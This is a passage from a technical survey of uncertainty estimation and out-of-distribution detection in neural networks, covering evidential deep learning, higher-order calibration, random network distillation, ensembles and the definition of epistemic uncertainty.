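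DDU's results also depend on the network. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* tested ImageNet networks on ImageNet-O, a set of unusually hard images of unknown classes. DDU raised the AUROC from 50.7% to 59.4% for ResNet-50, but only from 50.5% to 51.7% for VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This fits the claim that density is informative only if the features preserve differences between inputs. But the networks differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preserving distance.

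### Whether small changes to the input reveal more

The upper limit in the two-sided condition requires that small changes to an input have little effect on its features. *Perturbation consistency* tests for a similar property in the network's output, without changing how the network trains. The system alters an image slightly, runs the network again and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Kalita and Singh asked when this provides information that the original softmax output lacks. Their score combines how often the label stays the same with how much the confidence changes under six alterations, including blur, noise and a small rotation.

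The predicted label can change only if the *margin*, the gap between the two largest logits, is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logit vector. The factor is √2 because a change of a given length shrinks the margin most when the largest logit falls and the second-largest rises by the same amount. If the margin is 3 and the change has length 2, the margin can shrink by at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so the label stays the same.

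This inequality gives a test that needs only the original image. The system computes √2 times the largest logit change for each unlabelled calibration image. For an error level of 5% and 1,000 calibration images, it uses the 951st smallest value as a threshold and certifies a new image if the image's margin exceeds it. The chance that an image is certified and still changes label is at most 5%, provided the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images. A certified image can still have the wrong label, because the test only checks whether the label is stable.

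A further proposition shows that if the size and direction of the logit changes are independent of whether the prediction is correct, given the original logits, then no score that adds consistency can detect errors better than the best score based on those logits alone. The proposition doesn't establish that this condition holds, so Kalita and Singh compared correct and incorrect predictions with similar margins. The size of the logit change separated them with an AUROC of only 51.5%, close to chance.

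On unaltered images, consistency therefore detected errors less well than softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long. For one group of networks, its AUROC was 81.9%, against 87.6% for softmax confidence. With CIFAR-10 networks, it was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images, at 84.1% against 89.0% for house numbers and 84.4% against 85.3% for CIFAR-100. A version that used only the noise alteration did better on house numbers, at 91.0%, but not on CIFAR-100.

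Consistency helped when the input had corrupted the original logits. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, it detected errors 5 to 11 points better than the margin did, probably because blurring removes some of the noise that misled the network. The benefit almost disappeared when Kalita and Singh fitted a combination of consistency and confidence to other kinds of corruption and then applied it to noise. Consistency also detected images altered by a weak adversarial attack, with an AUROC of 83% against 37% for softmax confidence. An attacker who knew about the test and used a somewhat stronger attack could reduce consistency's AUROC to 9%, but only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

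## Whether a single network can be trained to report its own ignorance

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* measures unfamiliarity by fitting a density to the features of a trained network. Evidential networks are meant to learn such a measure during training. They output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a *second-order* prediction: a distribution over class probabilities. Its width is supposed to show how poorly the true probabilities are known. Learning this width is difficult because the training data contain labels but no examples of how wide the distribution should be.

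### Evidence in a Dirichlet distribution

For K classes, a Dirichlet distribution has K positive parameters α₁, …, α_K. The mean probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the parameters. Researchers often treat this sum as the amount of evidence, because it grows like a count of observations. For example, someone who starts with Dirichlet(1, 1) for an unknown coin and then sees 99 heads and 99 tails gets Dirichlet(100, 100).

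| | Dirichlet(1, 1) | Dirichlet(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Central 95% range | 0.03 to 0.97 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.193 | 0.002 |

An ordinary classifier outputs only the mean, so it could not express the difference.

### How the networks learn their evidence

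Malinin and Gales train prior networks by giving each input a target distribution. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) writes these targets in a common form. For a familiar input, each class has a parameter of 1, with a large amount ν added for the correct class. With three classes and ν = 100, the target is (1, 101, 1) for a familiar input from the second class and (1, 1, 1) for an outlier. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and the prediction, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

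The best prediction depends on the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Suppose there are only two classes, 1 and 7, and a familiar digit is labelled as each half the time. With the order that Malinin and Gales used first, the best prediction is about (0.21, 0.21). This has less total evidence than the outlier target of (1, 1), so the network would treat an ambiguous digit as more unknown than an outlier. With the reverse order, which they adopted later, the best prediction is (51, 51).

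Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, needs no outliers. If Q is the predicted Dirichlet distribution and e_y is the vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, its loss is

average over p drawn from Q of ‖p − e_y‖² + λ · KL(Q ‖ Dirichlet(1, …, 1))

The first term of the loss rewards accurate probabilities. The second pulls the prediction towards low evidence, with a strength set by λ. Later versions use log loss in the first term. In every version, the second term applies only to training inputs, so the loss does not determine how much evidence a digit classifier should output for a picture of a shoe. Some later methods therefore calculate the evidence from a density over features.

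### What the losses reward

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studies these losses on repeated tosses of one coin. Without the pull, the prediction with the lowest loss has no spread, however few tosses there have been. If three of four tosses are heads, the average log loss is 0.708 for Dirichlet(3, 1), 0.564 for Dirichlet(300, 100) and 0.562 for a distribution with all its mass on 0.75. All three have the same mean, but log loss is convex, so spreading the mass around that mean increases the loss. The same is true of squared error.

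The pull prevents this collapse, but it replaces it with a spread that depends on λ instead of on the amount of data. For log loss, Shen and colleagues derive the best prediction exactly. If η is the vector of true label probabilities for an input, it is

Dirichlet(1 + η₁/λ, …, 1 + η_K/λ)

This is the answer a Bayesian would give after 1/λ observations of that input. The next table compares it with real Bayesian updating for a fair coin, showing each distribution and its standard deviation.

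| Tosses | Bayesian updating | Log loss without the pull | Log loss with λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 3), 0.19 | all mass on 0.5, 0 | (51, 51), 0.05 |
| 100 | (51, 51), 0.05 | all mass on 0.5, 0 | (51, 51), 0.05 |
| 10,000 | (5001, 5001), 0.005 | all mass on 0.5, 0 | (51, 51), 0.05 |

The last column is right only when the number of tosses is 1/λ. Bayesian updating applies the prior once to the whole dataset, so its influence shrinks as data accumulate, but the evidential loss applies the prior's pull again for every training example, which keeps its influence from shrinking.

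The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on λ. For an input whose label is certain, the expected entropy should be zero, but with two classes the estimate is 0.25 if λ = 0.1 and 0.007 if λ = 0.001.

Shen and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained networks. As they increased the number of training images, test accuracy rose but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

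Bengs and colleagues argued in 2022 that a large λ prevents the prediction from ever converging to the truth, and that a small one makes it certain too early. Shen and colleagues point out that those proofs wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, when it is minus infinity. With any positive λ, the penalty on such a distribution is infinite, so the best prediction always keeps some spread. The objection still holds in the corrected form above, where the spread is positive but does not depend on the sample size.

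The simulations in the 2022 paper don't seem to contradict this. The spread does shrink as the number of tosses grows, but the reported values match a loss that applies the pull once to all the tosses together, as Bayesian updating does, rather than once per toss.

### One label reveals only the mean

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* whether any loss could be strictly proper for second-order predictions, meaning that only an honest report of uncertainty minimises its expected value.

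Suppose a forecaster's real uncertainty about a coin is the distribution Q, but the forecaster may report any distribution R. The loss L(R, y) compares the report with one observed label y. Its expected value under Q is

mean probability of heads · L(R, heads) + mean probability of tails · L(R, tails)

Only the mean of Q appears in this formula. A forecaster who knows nothing about the coin and one who knows it is nearly fair therefore have the same expected loss for every report, and the same reports are best for both. No loss can make Dirichlet(1, 1) the only best report for the first forecaster and Dirichlet(100, 100) the only best report for the second, so no second-order loss based on single labels is strictly proper.

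The 2023 theorem goes further. Under either of two conditions, it rules out any loss that makes the forecaster's real uncertainty even one of several best reports. The first condition is that the loss is always lower for the report with the higher mean probability for the observed label. As stated, this part of the theorem is too strong. With two classes, the squared error (1 − mean probability of the observed label)² meets the condition, and every report with the right mean, including the honest one, minimises its expected value. But this loss ignores the report's spread completely, so it doesn't help train a network to output that spread.

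Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference between first-order and second-order predictions. Labels are samples from the true probabilities, so they can correct a first-order prediction. Correcting a second-order prediction the same way would require samples of the probabilities themselves, but each input has only one true set of probabilities. They conclude that second-order learning has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the model outputs.

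### Comparison with retrained networks

One can measure how uncertain a training procedure is, without a prior, by repeating it. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defines a *reference distribution* as the spread of predictions for one input when an ordinary network is retrained on fresh datasets of the same size. This distribution depends on the architecture and the training method, so the paper doesn't treat it as the one true epistemic uncertainty.

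One test of evidential networks used a problem with one input and two classes, for which any number of datasets could be generated. Ordinary networks trained on 100 datasets provided an estimate of the reference distribution. Without a pull towards low evidence, evidential networks trained on the average loss of the sampled probabilities were almost certain everywhere. With the pull, their ranges widened but still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing λ between 0 and 0.5 did not remove the difference.

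Some evidential methods apply the loss to the mean prediction instead, which leaves the spread undetermined. Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the initial weights, and the total evidence varied widely between runs.

They describe the pull as setting an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of spread over the training examples. Their theorem says that for any source of data, some value of λ gives the wrong spread for some input. This doesn't rule out a value of λ that works well. The stronger objection is that one can't tell from the labels which value that is.

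Evidential networks can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because detection needs only the right order of scores, as Jürgens and colleagues note. Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks with energy training. If minus the log of the total evidence is treated as the energy, a prior network with ten classes and ν = 1,000 learns an energy of about −6.9 for familiar inputs and −2.3 for outliers. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, detection always improved as they reduced λ, which sets the strength of the pull towards low evidence, from 0.1 to 0.0001, even though this pull is meant to keep the network from being overconfident.

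### The dispute over bias

Even a perfect match with the reference distribution might not be enough, because retrained networks can all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, argue that this shared error, or *bias*, is part of epistemic uncertainty and that current methods miss it. Their criticism also applies to Bayesian networks and deep ensembles.

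The main example is a network that predicts a number and the variance of the noise around it. If the true noise has a variance of 0.01 but the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the variance that fits the data best is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The network's error then looks like noise in the data. If every member of an ensemble makes the same error, their predictions match, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays low.

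This happened with a deep ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The ensemble failed to fit the oscillations and assigned that region high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth.

They also argue that ensembles miss part of the variation between networks. Members trained on the same data from different random starts show how predictions vary with the start, but not with the dataset. When they retrained networks on 20 datasets with ten random starts each, the predictions varied more than those of a ten-member ensemble. Every other method they tested also underestimated this variation, even one that trained each member on a resampled dataset.

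Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, replies that second-order predictions can still be trusted locally if they pass a test called *epistemic calibration*. In a problem with two classes, the test requires that, among all inputs that receive the same second-order distribution, the share r of positive labels equals the distribution's mean. Hoarau proves that this holds exactly when the average of (r − p)², over probabilities p drawn from the distribution, equals the distribution's variance.

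The second form seems to check the reported uncertainty against real errors, but it doesn't. For any distribution,

average of (r − p)² = (r − mean)² + variance

so the condition holds exactly when r equals the mean, whatever the variance. If half the inputs in a group are positive, Dirichlet(1, 1) and Dirichlet(100, 100) both pass.

The test can still find errors that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose a network predicts a narrow distribution for one group and a wide distribution for another, equally large group, both with a mean of 0.8. If 95% of the first group and 65% of the second are positive, ordinary calibration pools the groups and finds the expected 80%. Epistemic calibration checks each group separately and finds that neither matches its predicted mean.

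Hoarau's impossibility theorem is that, in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. In the example, the spread helps predict the label only because the means are wrong. Correcting the means to 0.95 and 0.65 would make the model pass the test, but the spread would no longer help predict the label.

Hoarau presents the theorem as complementary to the argument of Jiménez and colleagues, and it does not answer their objection. A network that predicts 50% for a group of cases, half of them clearly positive and half clearly negative, passes the test even if it reports that the outcome of each case is random. With one label per input, no test can catch this mistake unless something else separates the two halves.

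### Two labels for the same input

Training on two labels per input can show whether a network is unsure because the input is ambiguous or because the network is ignorant. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast, and predicts 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan might be ambiguous, or half might clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the network unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

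The chance that both doctors say "cast" is the average of p² over the group of scans, where p is the true probability that a doctor says "cast" for a given scan. Subtracting the square of the average p gives the variance of the true probabilities, which could not be determined from one label per scan.

| True probabilities in the group | Both say "cast" | Doctors disagree | Variance | Chance of a second "cast" after a first |
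|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.083 | 67% |
| Half 0, half 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 | 100% |

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses this to train a network on pairs of labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It proves that if the predicted pairs are calibrated, the network's estimates of the mean and covariance of the true probabilities are calibrated too.

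The title refers to a network that is given the first label before it predicts the second. The first label doesn't help if the network's predicted probabilities already match the true ones, but otherwise the network can lower its loss by copying from that label, like a student who doesn't know the answer. The amount of copying therefore measures what the network has not learned. The last column of the table shows how much copying helps in each group.

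Paired labels also address part of the objection about bias. If every member of an ensemble predicts 50% for clear scans, the ensemble's mutual information is zero, but the mistake still shows in the doctors' labels, which agree.

The labels must be independent, however. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's label, ambiguous scans will look clear and the method will count their randomness as the network's ignorance. Some outcomes also can't be sampled twice, such as whether a given patient recovers.

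### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from the variance to the whole distribution. A network is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that receive the same second-order prediction, the true label probabilities are distributed exactly as predicted. For the three groups in the table, the right predictions are a single point at 0.5, an even spread from 0 to 1, and half the probability at 0 and half at 1. By contrast, any of the three predictions would satisfy epistemic calibration for any of the three groups.

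If a network is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty provably equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs that receive the same prediction. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the average KL divergence of those inputs' true label probabilities from their mean. The proof requires no assumption about the data distribution, whereas the usual guarantee for Bayesian methods assumes that the model class contains the truth.

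Checking the full condition would require the true probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues define a weaker version for k independent labels per input. With k = 1 it is ordinary calibration, and its gap from the full condition shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels per input are enough to estimate some measures of uncertainty. In a two-class problem, for example, two independent labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the rate of disagreement in the group estimates the average of 2p(1 − p) over that group.

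An existing classifier can be adapted without retraining. The procedure groups inputs by their current prediction, collects k labels for each input sampled from a group, and uses the resulting vote shares as the group's second-order prediction. With K classes, the number of samples needed grows like Kᵏ. For ten classes, Kᵏ is 100 with two labels per input and 100,000 with five.

"Epistemic" means something different here than in the work of Jürgens and colleagues. Their reference distribution usually narrows as the dataset grows. Higher-order calibration measures how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that the network treats alike, and more data won't reduce that variation if the network still treats those inputs alike. A network that ignores its input and always predicts the same mixture can be perfectly calibrated in this sense.

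### Inputs outside the training distribution

All these guarantees are averages over the distribution that produced the labelled data. Suppose the network gives the same narrow distribution around 50% to a thousand truly ambiguous scans and to a photograph of a shoe. It can still be perfectly calibrated, because the photograph has no weight in the average. The network could give every out-of-distribution input the narrowest possible distribution and still satisfy the theorem.

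Collecting two labels for such inputs could help with a blurred scan, since doctors can still read it, but not with the shoe, since there is no true probability that a shoe needs a cast.

Paired labels may still have an indirect effect. A network that has learned to copy from the first label when it can't tell scans apart might also copy when given an unfamiliar input. That depends on how the network generalises, which the theorems don't cover.

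Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions instead of learning the spread from labels. This process is called *distillation*. It gives each training input several sets of probabilities, the kind of data that Bengs and colleagues found missing. Distilled networks detected unfamiliar inputs better than the standard evidential methods, especially for CIFAR-100, though training the extra networks takes more computation.

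Distillation can only pass on the uncertainty that the original networks have. Shen and colleagues state that it relies on the assumption that, with enough data, those networks come to agree on familiar inputs but still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

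## Whether ensembles and Bayesian inference are a sound standard for single networks

Distillation trains one network to reproduce the disagreement among several. Some theoretical work uses the same standard, proving that a method that needs less computation gives the same uncertainty as a deep ensemble or Bayesian inference. Such a proof justifies the method only if the uncertainty from the ensemble or the Bayesian posterior is itself reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

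### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. The *target* keeps its initial weights. Training adjusts the *predictor* to minimise the squared difference between the two networks' outputs on the training inputs. For a new input, that squared difference is the uncertainty score. Training makes the networks agree on the training inputs but does not require them to agree elsewhere. The method needs no labels and leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged.

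Zanger and colleagues prove that, in infinitely wide networks, this copying error matches the variance of a deep ensemble up to a constant factor. The proof starts from the way gradient descent on the squared loss changes a network's output f(x). If X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels,

rate of change of f(x) = −Θ(x, X) · (f(X) − Y)

Θ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step that changes the output at one input also changes it at another. In an ordinary network Θ changes during training. In an infinitely wide one it stays fixed and doesn't depend on the random initial weights, so the equation is linear and has an exact solution. At the end of training,

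f(x) = f₀(x) + A(x) · (Y − f₀(X)), with A(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

where f₀ is the untrained network. All members of an ensemble share A, X and Y, and differ only in f₀. A member's deviation from the ensemble mean is therefore f₀(x) − A(x) f₀(X), which doesn't contain the labels.

The RND error e, the predictor's output minus the target's, follows the same equation with zero in place of the labels. After training it equals e₀(x) − A(x) e₀(X). This is the ensemble formula with e₀ in place of f₀. Since e₀ is the difference between two independent random networks, its variance is twice that of one network, and the expected squared error is twice the ensemble variance at every input. (The corollary as printed omits the factor of two, but its proof and a later theorem include it.)

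Suppose there is a single training input, untrained outputs have variance 1 everywhere, and the output at a new input has a correlation of 0.9 with the output at the training input. If A is also 0.9, the ensemble variance is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, and the expected RND error is 0.38. If the correlation and A are both 0, the variance is 1 and the expected error is 2.

RND networks usually have several outputs, called heads, and average the squared error over them. Zanger and colleagues show that the heads of an infinitely wide network are statistically independent, even though they share all the hidden layers. Half the average squared error over K heads then has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. The ensemble needs one extra member because its mean has to be estimated, whereas the RND error has a known mean of zero.

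This distribution also shows how noisy the variance estimate from a small ensemble is. The estimate's standard deviation is √(2/K) times the true variance, which is 71% for five networks and 6% for 513.

### A target that gives a Bayesian posterior

Even an infinite ensemble of this kind is not a Bayesian posterior, because its variance involves two different kernels: Θ and the covariance κ of the untrained networks. If a Gaussian process has Θ as its prior covariance and the observations have no noise, the posterior variance is

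Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

The trained RND error would have this variance if the initial error e₀ had covariance Θ, and Zanger and colleagues give e₀ that covariance by changing the target. Θ is a sum of contributions from the layers, and the untrained predictor already supplies the last layer's contribution, which equals κ. The new target supplies the rest. It is a random weighted sum of the gradients of the predictor's initial output with respect to the earlier layers' weights.

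This modified network's errors are random draws from the exact Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero. Adding one of these errors to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a sample from the unshifted distribution, and K heads can provide up to K independent samples.

Zanger and colleagues checked both results on small two-layer networks with ten training points in three dimensions. They compared ensemble variances, estimated from 512 separate networks, to the errors of RND networks that had 512 heads. The difference fell steeply as the networks became wider, and the trend was already visible at practical widths.

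In the earlier paper *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) also estimate uncertainty by fitting networks to random functions drawn from a prior. They prove that the estimates are at least as large as, rather than equal to, the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they converge to zero as the amount of data grows.

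The inequality should hold on average because no predictor given only a random function's values at the training inputs can have a smaller expected squared error elsewhere than the posterior variance. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the posterior variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. A predictor that multiplies the training value by 0.5 instead of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.35. Copying the random function poorly therefore overstates the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. But the guarantee is relative to the prior. If functions drawn from the prior vary much less than the true function, the Bayesian uncertainty is too low, and an estimate slightly above it may be too low as well.

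### What infinite width leaves out

The theorems of Zanger and colleagues hold under these conditions:

- The networks are fully connected and infinitely wide, with a particular scaling of the weights.
- The predictor and the ensemble members have the same architecture, as does the target in the standard version.
- Training minimises squared error on the whole dataset at every step, in infinitely small steps, until it converges.
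- The dataset stays fixed.

These conditions exclude classifiers trained with cross-entropy and training on small random batches. They also exclude reinforcement learning, the original use of RND, where an agent keeps collecting new data. The quantity matched is the variance of a numerical output, so the theorems don't imply that class probabilities should become flatter.

The most important omission is feature learning. Because Θ is fixed before training starts, the labels don't affect which inputs the network treats as similar. Yet learned features help explain why ordinary classifiers detect many unfamiliar images and, through feature collapse, why they miss others.

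If a measurement is irrelevant to the label, all the members of an ensemble of classifiers may learn to ignore it. Their predictions will then agree even on an input where that measurement is highly abnormal. An RND predictor copies a random function that depends on every measurement, so its error may still rise on that input. In networks that learn features, the two methods can therefore differ on the inputs that a detector has to catch, and RND could be the better of the two. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far their equivalence extends to such networks.

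### The limit on how much an ensemble can disagree

Aldomà and colleagues question whether the ensemble is a sound standard. Mutual information measures how much a label would reveal about which member is right. With M equally weighted members, there are only M possibilities, so the mutual information can't exceed log M. For five members, the limit is 1.61 nats, whatever the input.

They derive the limit from bounds on predictive entropy. The bounds use q(y), the highest probability that any of the ensemble's M members gives label y. If L is the average of −log q(y), weighted by the ensemble's prediction, then the predictive entropy lies between L and L + log M. The table shows three ensembles of five members with ten classes.

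| Members' predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certain of the same class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each certain of a different class | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| All uniform | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

An ensemble of five fully confident members can't reach the entropy of a uniform prediction, 2.30, even if its members disagree as much as possible. Aldomà and colleagues conclude that disagreement saturates, so inputs that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are can get similar scores.

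The bound matters only for inputs on which the members already disagree strongly, and a detector would flag those anyway. With ten classes, ten members would be enough to reach the maximum of 2.30, although with the thousand classes of ImageNet, five members remain far below the maximum of 6.91. The variance that RND reproduces has no such bound, because the outputs are unbounded. The failure in the first row is more serious, because all the members make the same confident mistake, and adding members helps only if some of them predict differently.

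### An experiment with CIFAR-10 and house numbers

Aldomà and colleagues trained an ensemble of five small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers (SVHN). The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. The mutual information of the house numbers was not systematically higher than that of the CIFAR-10 images.

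Images with higher aleatoric uncertainty also had higher epistemic uncertainty on average. When the researchers increased the share of house numbers, average epistemic uncertainty fell at a given level of aleatoric uncertainty, which suggests that house numbers caused less disagreement than equally ambiguous CIFAR-10 images.

They then rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest. Epistemic uncertainty was the worst score for choosing which images to reject. Aleatoric uncertainty and softmax confidence both did better, although the usual advice is to detect unfamiliar inputs by their epistemic uncertainty. Aldomà and colleagues cite several benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 with similar results.

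However, the networks in this experiment were weak. They classified only about 68% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so uncertainty was warranted on many familiar images. In the stronger CIFAR-10 networks that Hofman and colleagues tested, a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty detected far OOD images slightly better than an ordinary network did. The result from the weaker networks therefore shows only that disagreement can be a poor detector.

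Another of their tests gives the decomposition some support. They swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in the training set. Average aleatoric uncertainty rose and epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant, as expected with noisier labels. Across individual images, though, the two kinds of uncertainty remained as closely linked as before.

### The case for modelling the inputs

Both parts of predictive entropy take the input x as given. Aldomà and colleagues argue that a system also has to ask how plausible x is under the distribution of the training data, which they call *domain uncertainty*. They would model the joint distribution

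p(x, y | data) = p(x | data) · p(y | x, data)

An unfamiliar input could then get a low joint probability even if the classifier is certain of its label. In the rejection test, weighting softmax confidence by the true input density substantially improved accuracy on the remaining images. But the true density is unavailable in practice, so this result shows only how much a perfect density model could add.

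Real density models are far from perfect. Generative models sometimes assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, partly because they favour simple images. A low joint probability of input and label can also mean either that the input is strange or that its label is unclear.

Li and colleagues object that even a perfect density model of familiar inputs is not enough to identify outliers. Whether x is an outlier depends on the ratio of its density among outliers to its density among familiar inputs, and p(x) gives only the second. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring inputs by the true familiar density is equivalent to ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Scoring them by x itself gives 92.1%, because larger values of x are more likely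 to be outliers. A density model whose mean is far below 0 ranks inputs in this better order, although it describes the familiar data very badly.

They found the same conflict with real features. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then deliberately made the fit worse by moving the covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse.

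This objection depends on knowing where the outliers are. A designer who doesn't know that they lie to the right has no reason to score inputs by x rather than by distance from 0. The density p(x) is then a reasonable default score, but it is the best possible one only if outliers are spread evenly over the input space, and whether they are depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs.

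### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses an input X that is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When X = 0, the labels are fair coin flips, independent of J. When X = 1, the label equals J. All the training data have X = 0, and the task is to predict the label at X = 1.

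The training data contain no information about J, so the prediction is 50/50 however many examples there are. Anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The mutual information between the label and J is log 2, or 0.69, for every sample size. Yet observing one label at X = 1 would reduce it to zero. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere.

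The example is extreme because the training data never include X = 1, but rare inputs behave almost the same way. If one training input in a million has X = 1, the expected uncertainty is log 2 times the chance that no such input has appeared yet.

| Training examples | Expected epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00003 |

More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose J and the label are two independent coin flips. Learning the label gives no information about J, so their mutual information is zero. If we then observe only whether they match, each determines the other, and the mutual information rises to log 2.

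### Two ways for ensemble disagreement to go wrong

The mutual information in this example is a property of the problem, and a practical system would have to estimate it. Young proves that disagreement among an ensemble's members can fail as an estimate in opposite ways.

One theorem covers networks trained on many simulated problems, each with its own value of J. Half of these problems have the label 0 at X = 1 and half have the label 1, so predicting 50/50 gives the lowest log loss. If training works, every member of the ensemble learns this prediction and their disagreement disappears, even though the true epistemic uncertainty is unchanged. An ensemble that represented this uncertainty correctly would have half its members predict 0 and half predict 1.

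Young tested a noisy version in which the label at X = 1 equals J with probability 0.9. The true epistemic uncertainty is then 0.368 nats. The estimate from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end.

The mutual information disappears but the predictive entropy stays high, as also happens after training on outliers, so a detector based on predictive entropy would still flag the input.

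The other theorem is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all train on one dataset. It covers linear models with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so in every other direction the weights keep their random initial values. If those values have standard deviation α, the ensemble variance at x is

α² · ‖x⊥‖²

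where x⊥ is the part of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. For a Bayesian whose prior on the weights has standard deviation τ, the variance is τ²‖x⊥‖². Suppose the only training input is (1, 0) and the new input is (1, 2), so that x⊥ has length 2. With τ = 1 the Bayesian variance is 4. The ensemble variance is 0.04 if α = 0.1 and 400 if α = 10, although α is only a setting of the training procedure. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the formula matched the variance of real ensembles with a median error of 1.9%.

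In the linear model, the ensemble variance is (α/τ)² times the Bayesian variance at every input, so both rank inputs in the same order and have the same AUROC. Young's conclusion that disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty is therefore too strong for detection. A wrong α matters when someone uses the size of the variance, for example to decide whether a prediction is safe to use.

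The result also fits Zanger and colleagues' analysis, in which the ensemble variance comes entirely from the untrained networks. Their modified target gives the exact posterior because it turns the initial errors into a sample from the prior.

### Whether the posterior collapses as data accumulate

Li and colleagues make a seemingly opposite argument, that epistemic uncertainty can't be a measure of unfamiliarity. With unlimited in-distribution data, they write, the posterior over the parameters collapses to a single setting, so no epistemic uncertainty remains for any input, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

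They illustrate this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier is a linear layer on features from a network trained on ImageNet, and it uses the last-layer Laplace approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues used to limit confidence far from the data. As the training set for these three classes grew, the posterior narrowed, and OOD detection got worse until it was close to that of a single network.

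As training data grows, the uncertainty stays at log 2 in Young's example but vanishes in this one. The two arguments differ in whether the training inputs eventually determine every parameter that affects predictions elsewhere, a property called *identifiability*. In a linear model with the logit w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, if both features vary in the training data, enough examples determine both weights and therefore the prediction for every other input. If z₂ is always zero in training, the data contain no information about w₂, so for a new input with z₂ = 5, the variance of the logit stays at least 25 times the prior variance of w₂.

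Li and colleagues' linear layer probably belongs to the identifiable case, since the features of a large network vary in most directions even among familiar images. A whole deep network is much more flexible, so many functions can agree on all familiar images and differ on others. Even unlimited familiar data therefore may not produce a collapse. How much uncertainty remains depends on how strongly the network's architecture and prior connect familiar images with unfamiliar ones.

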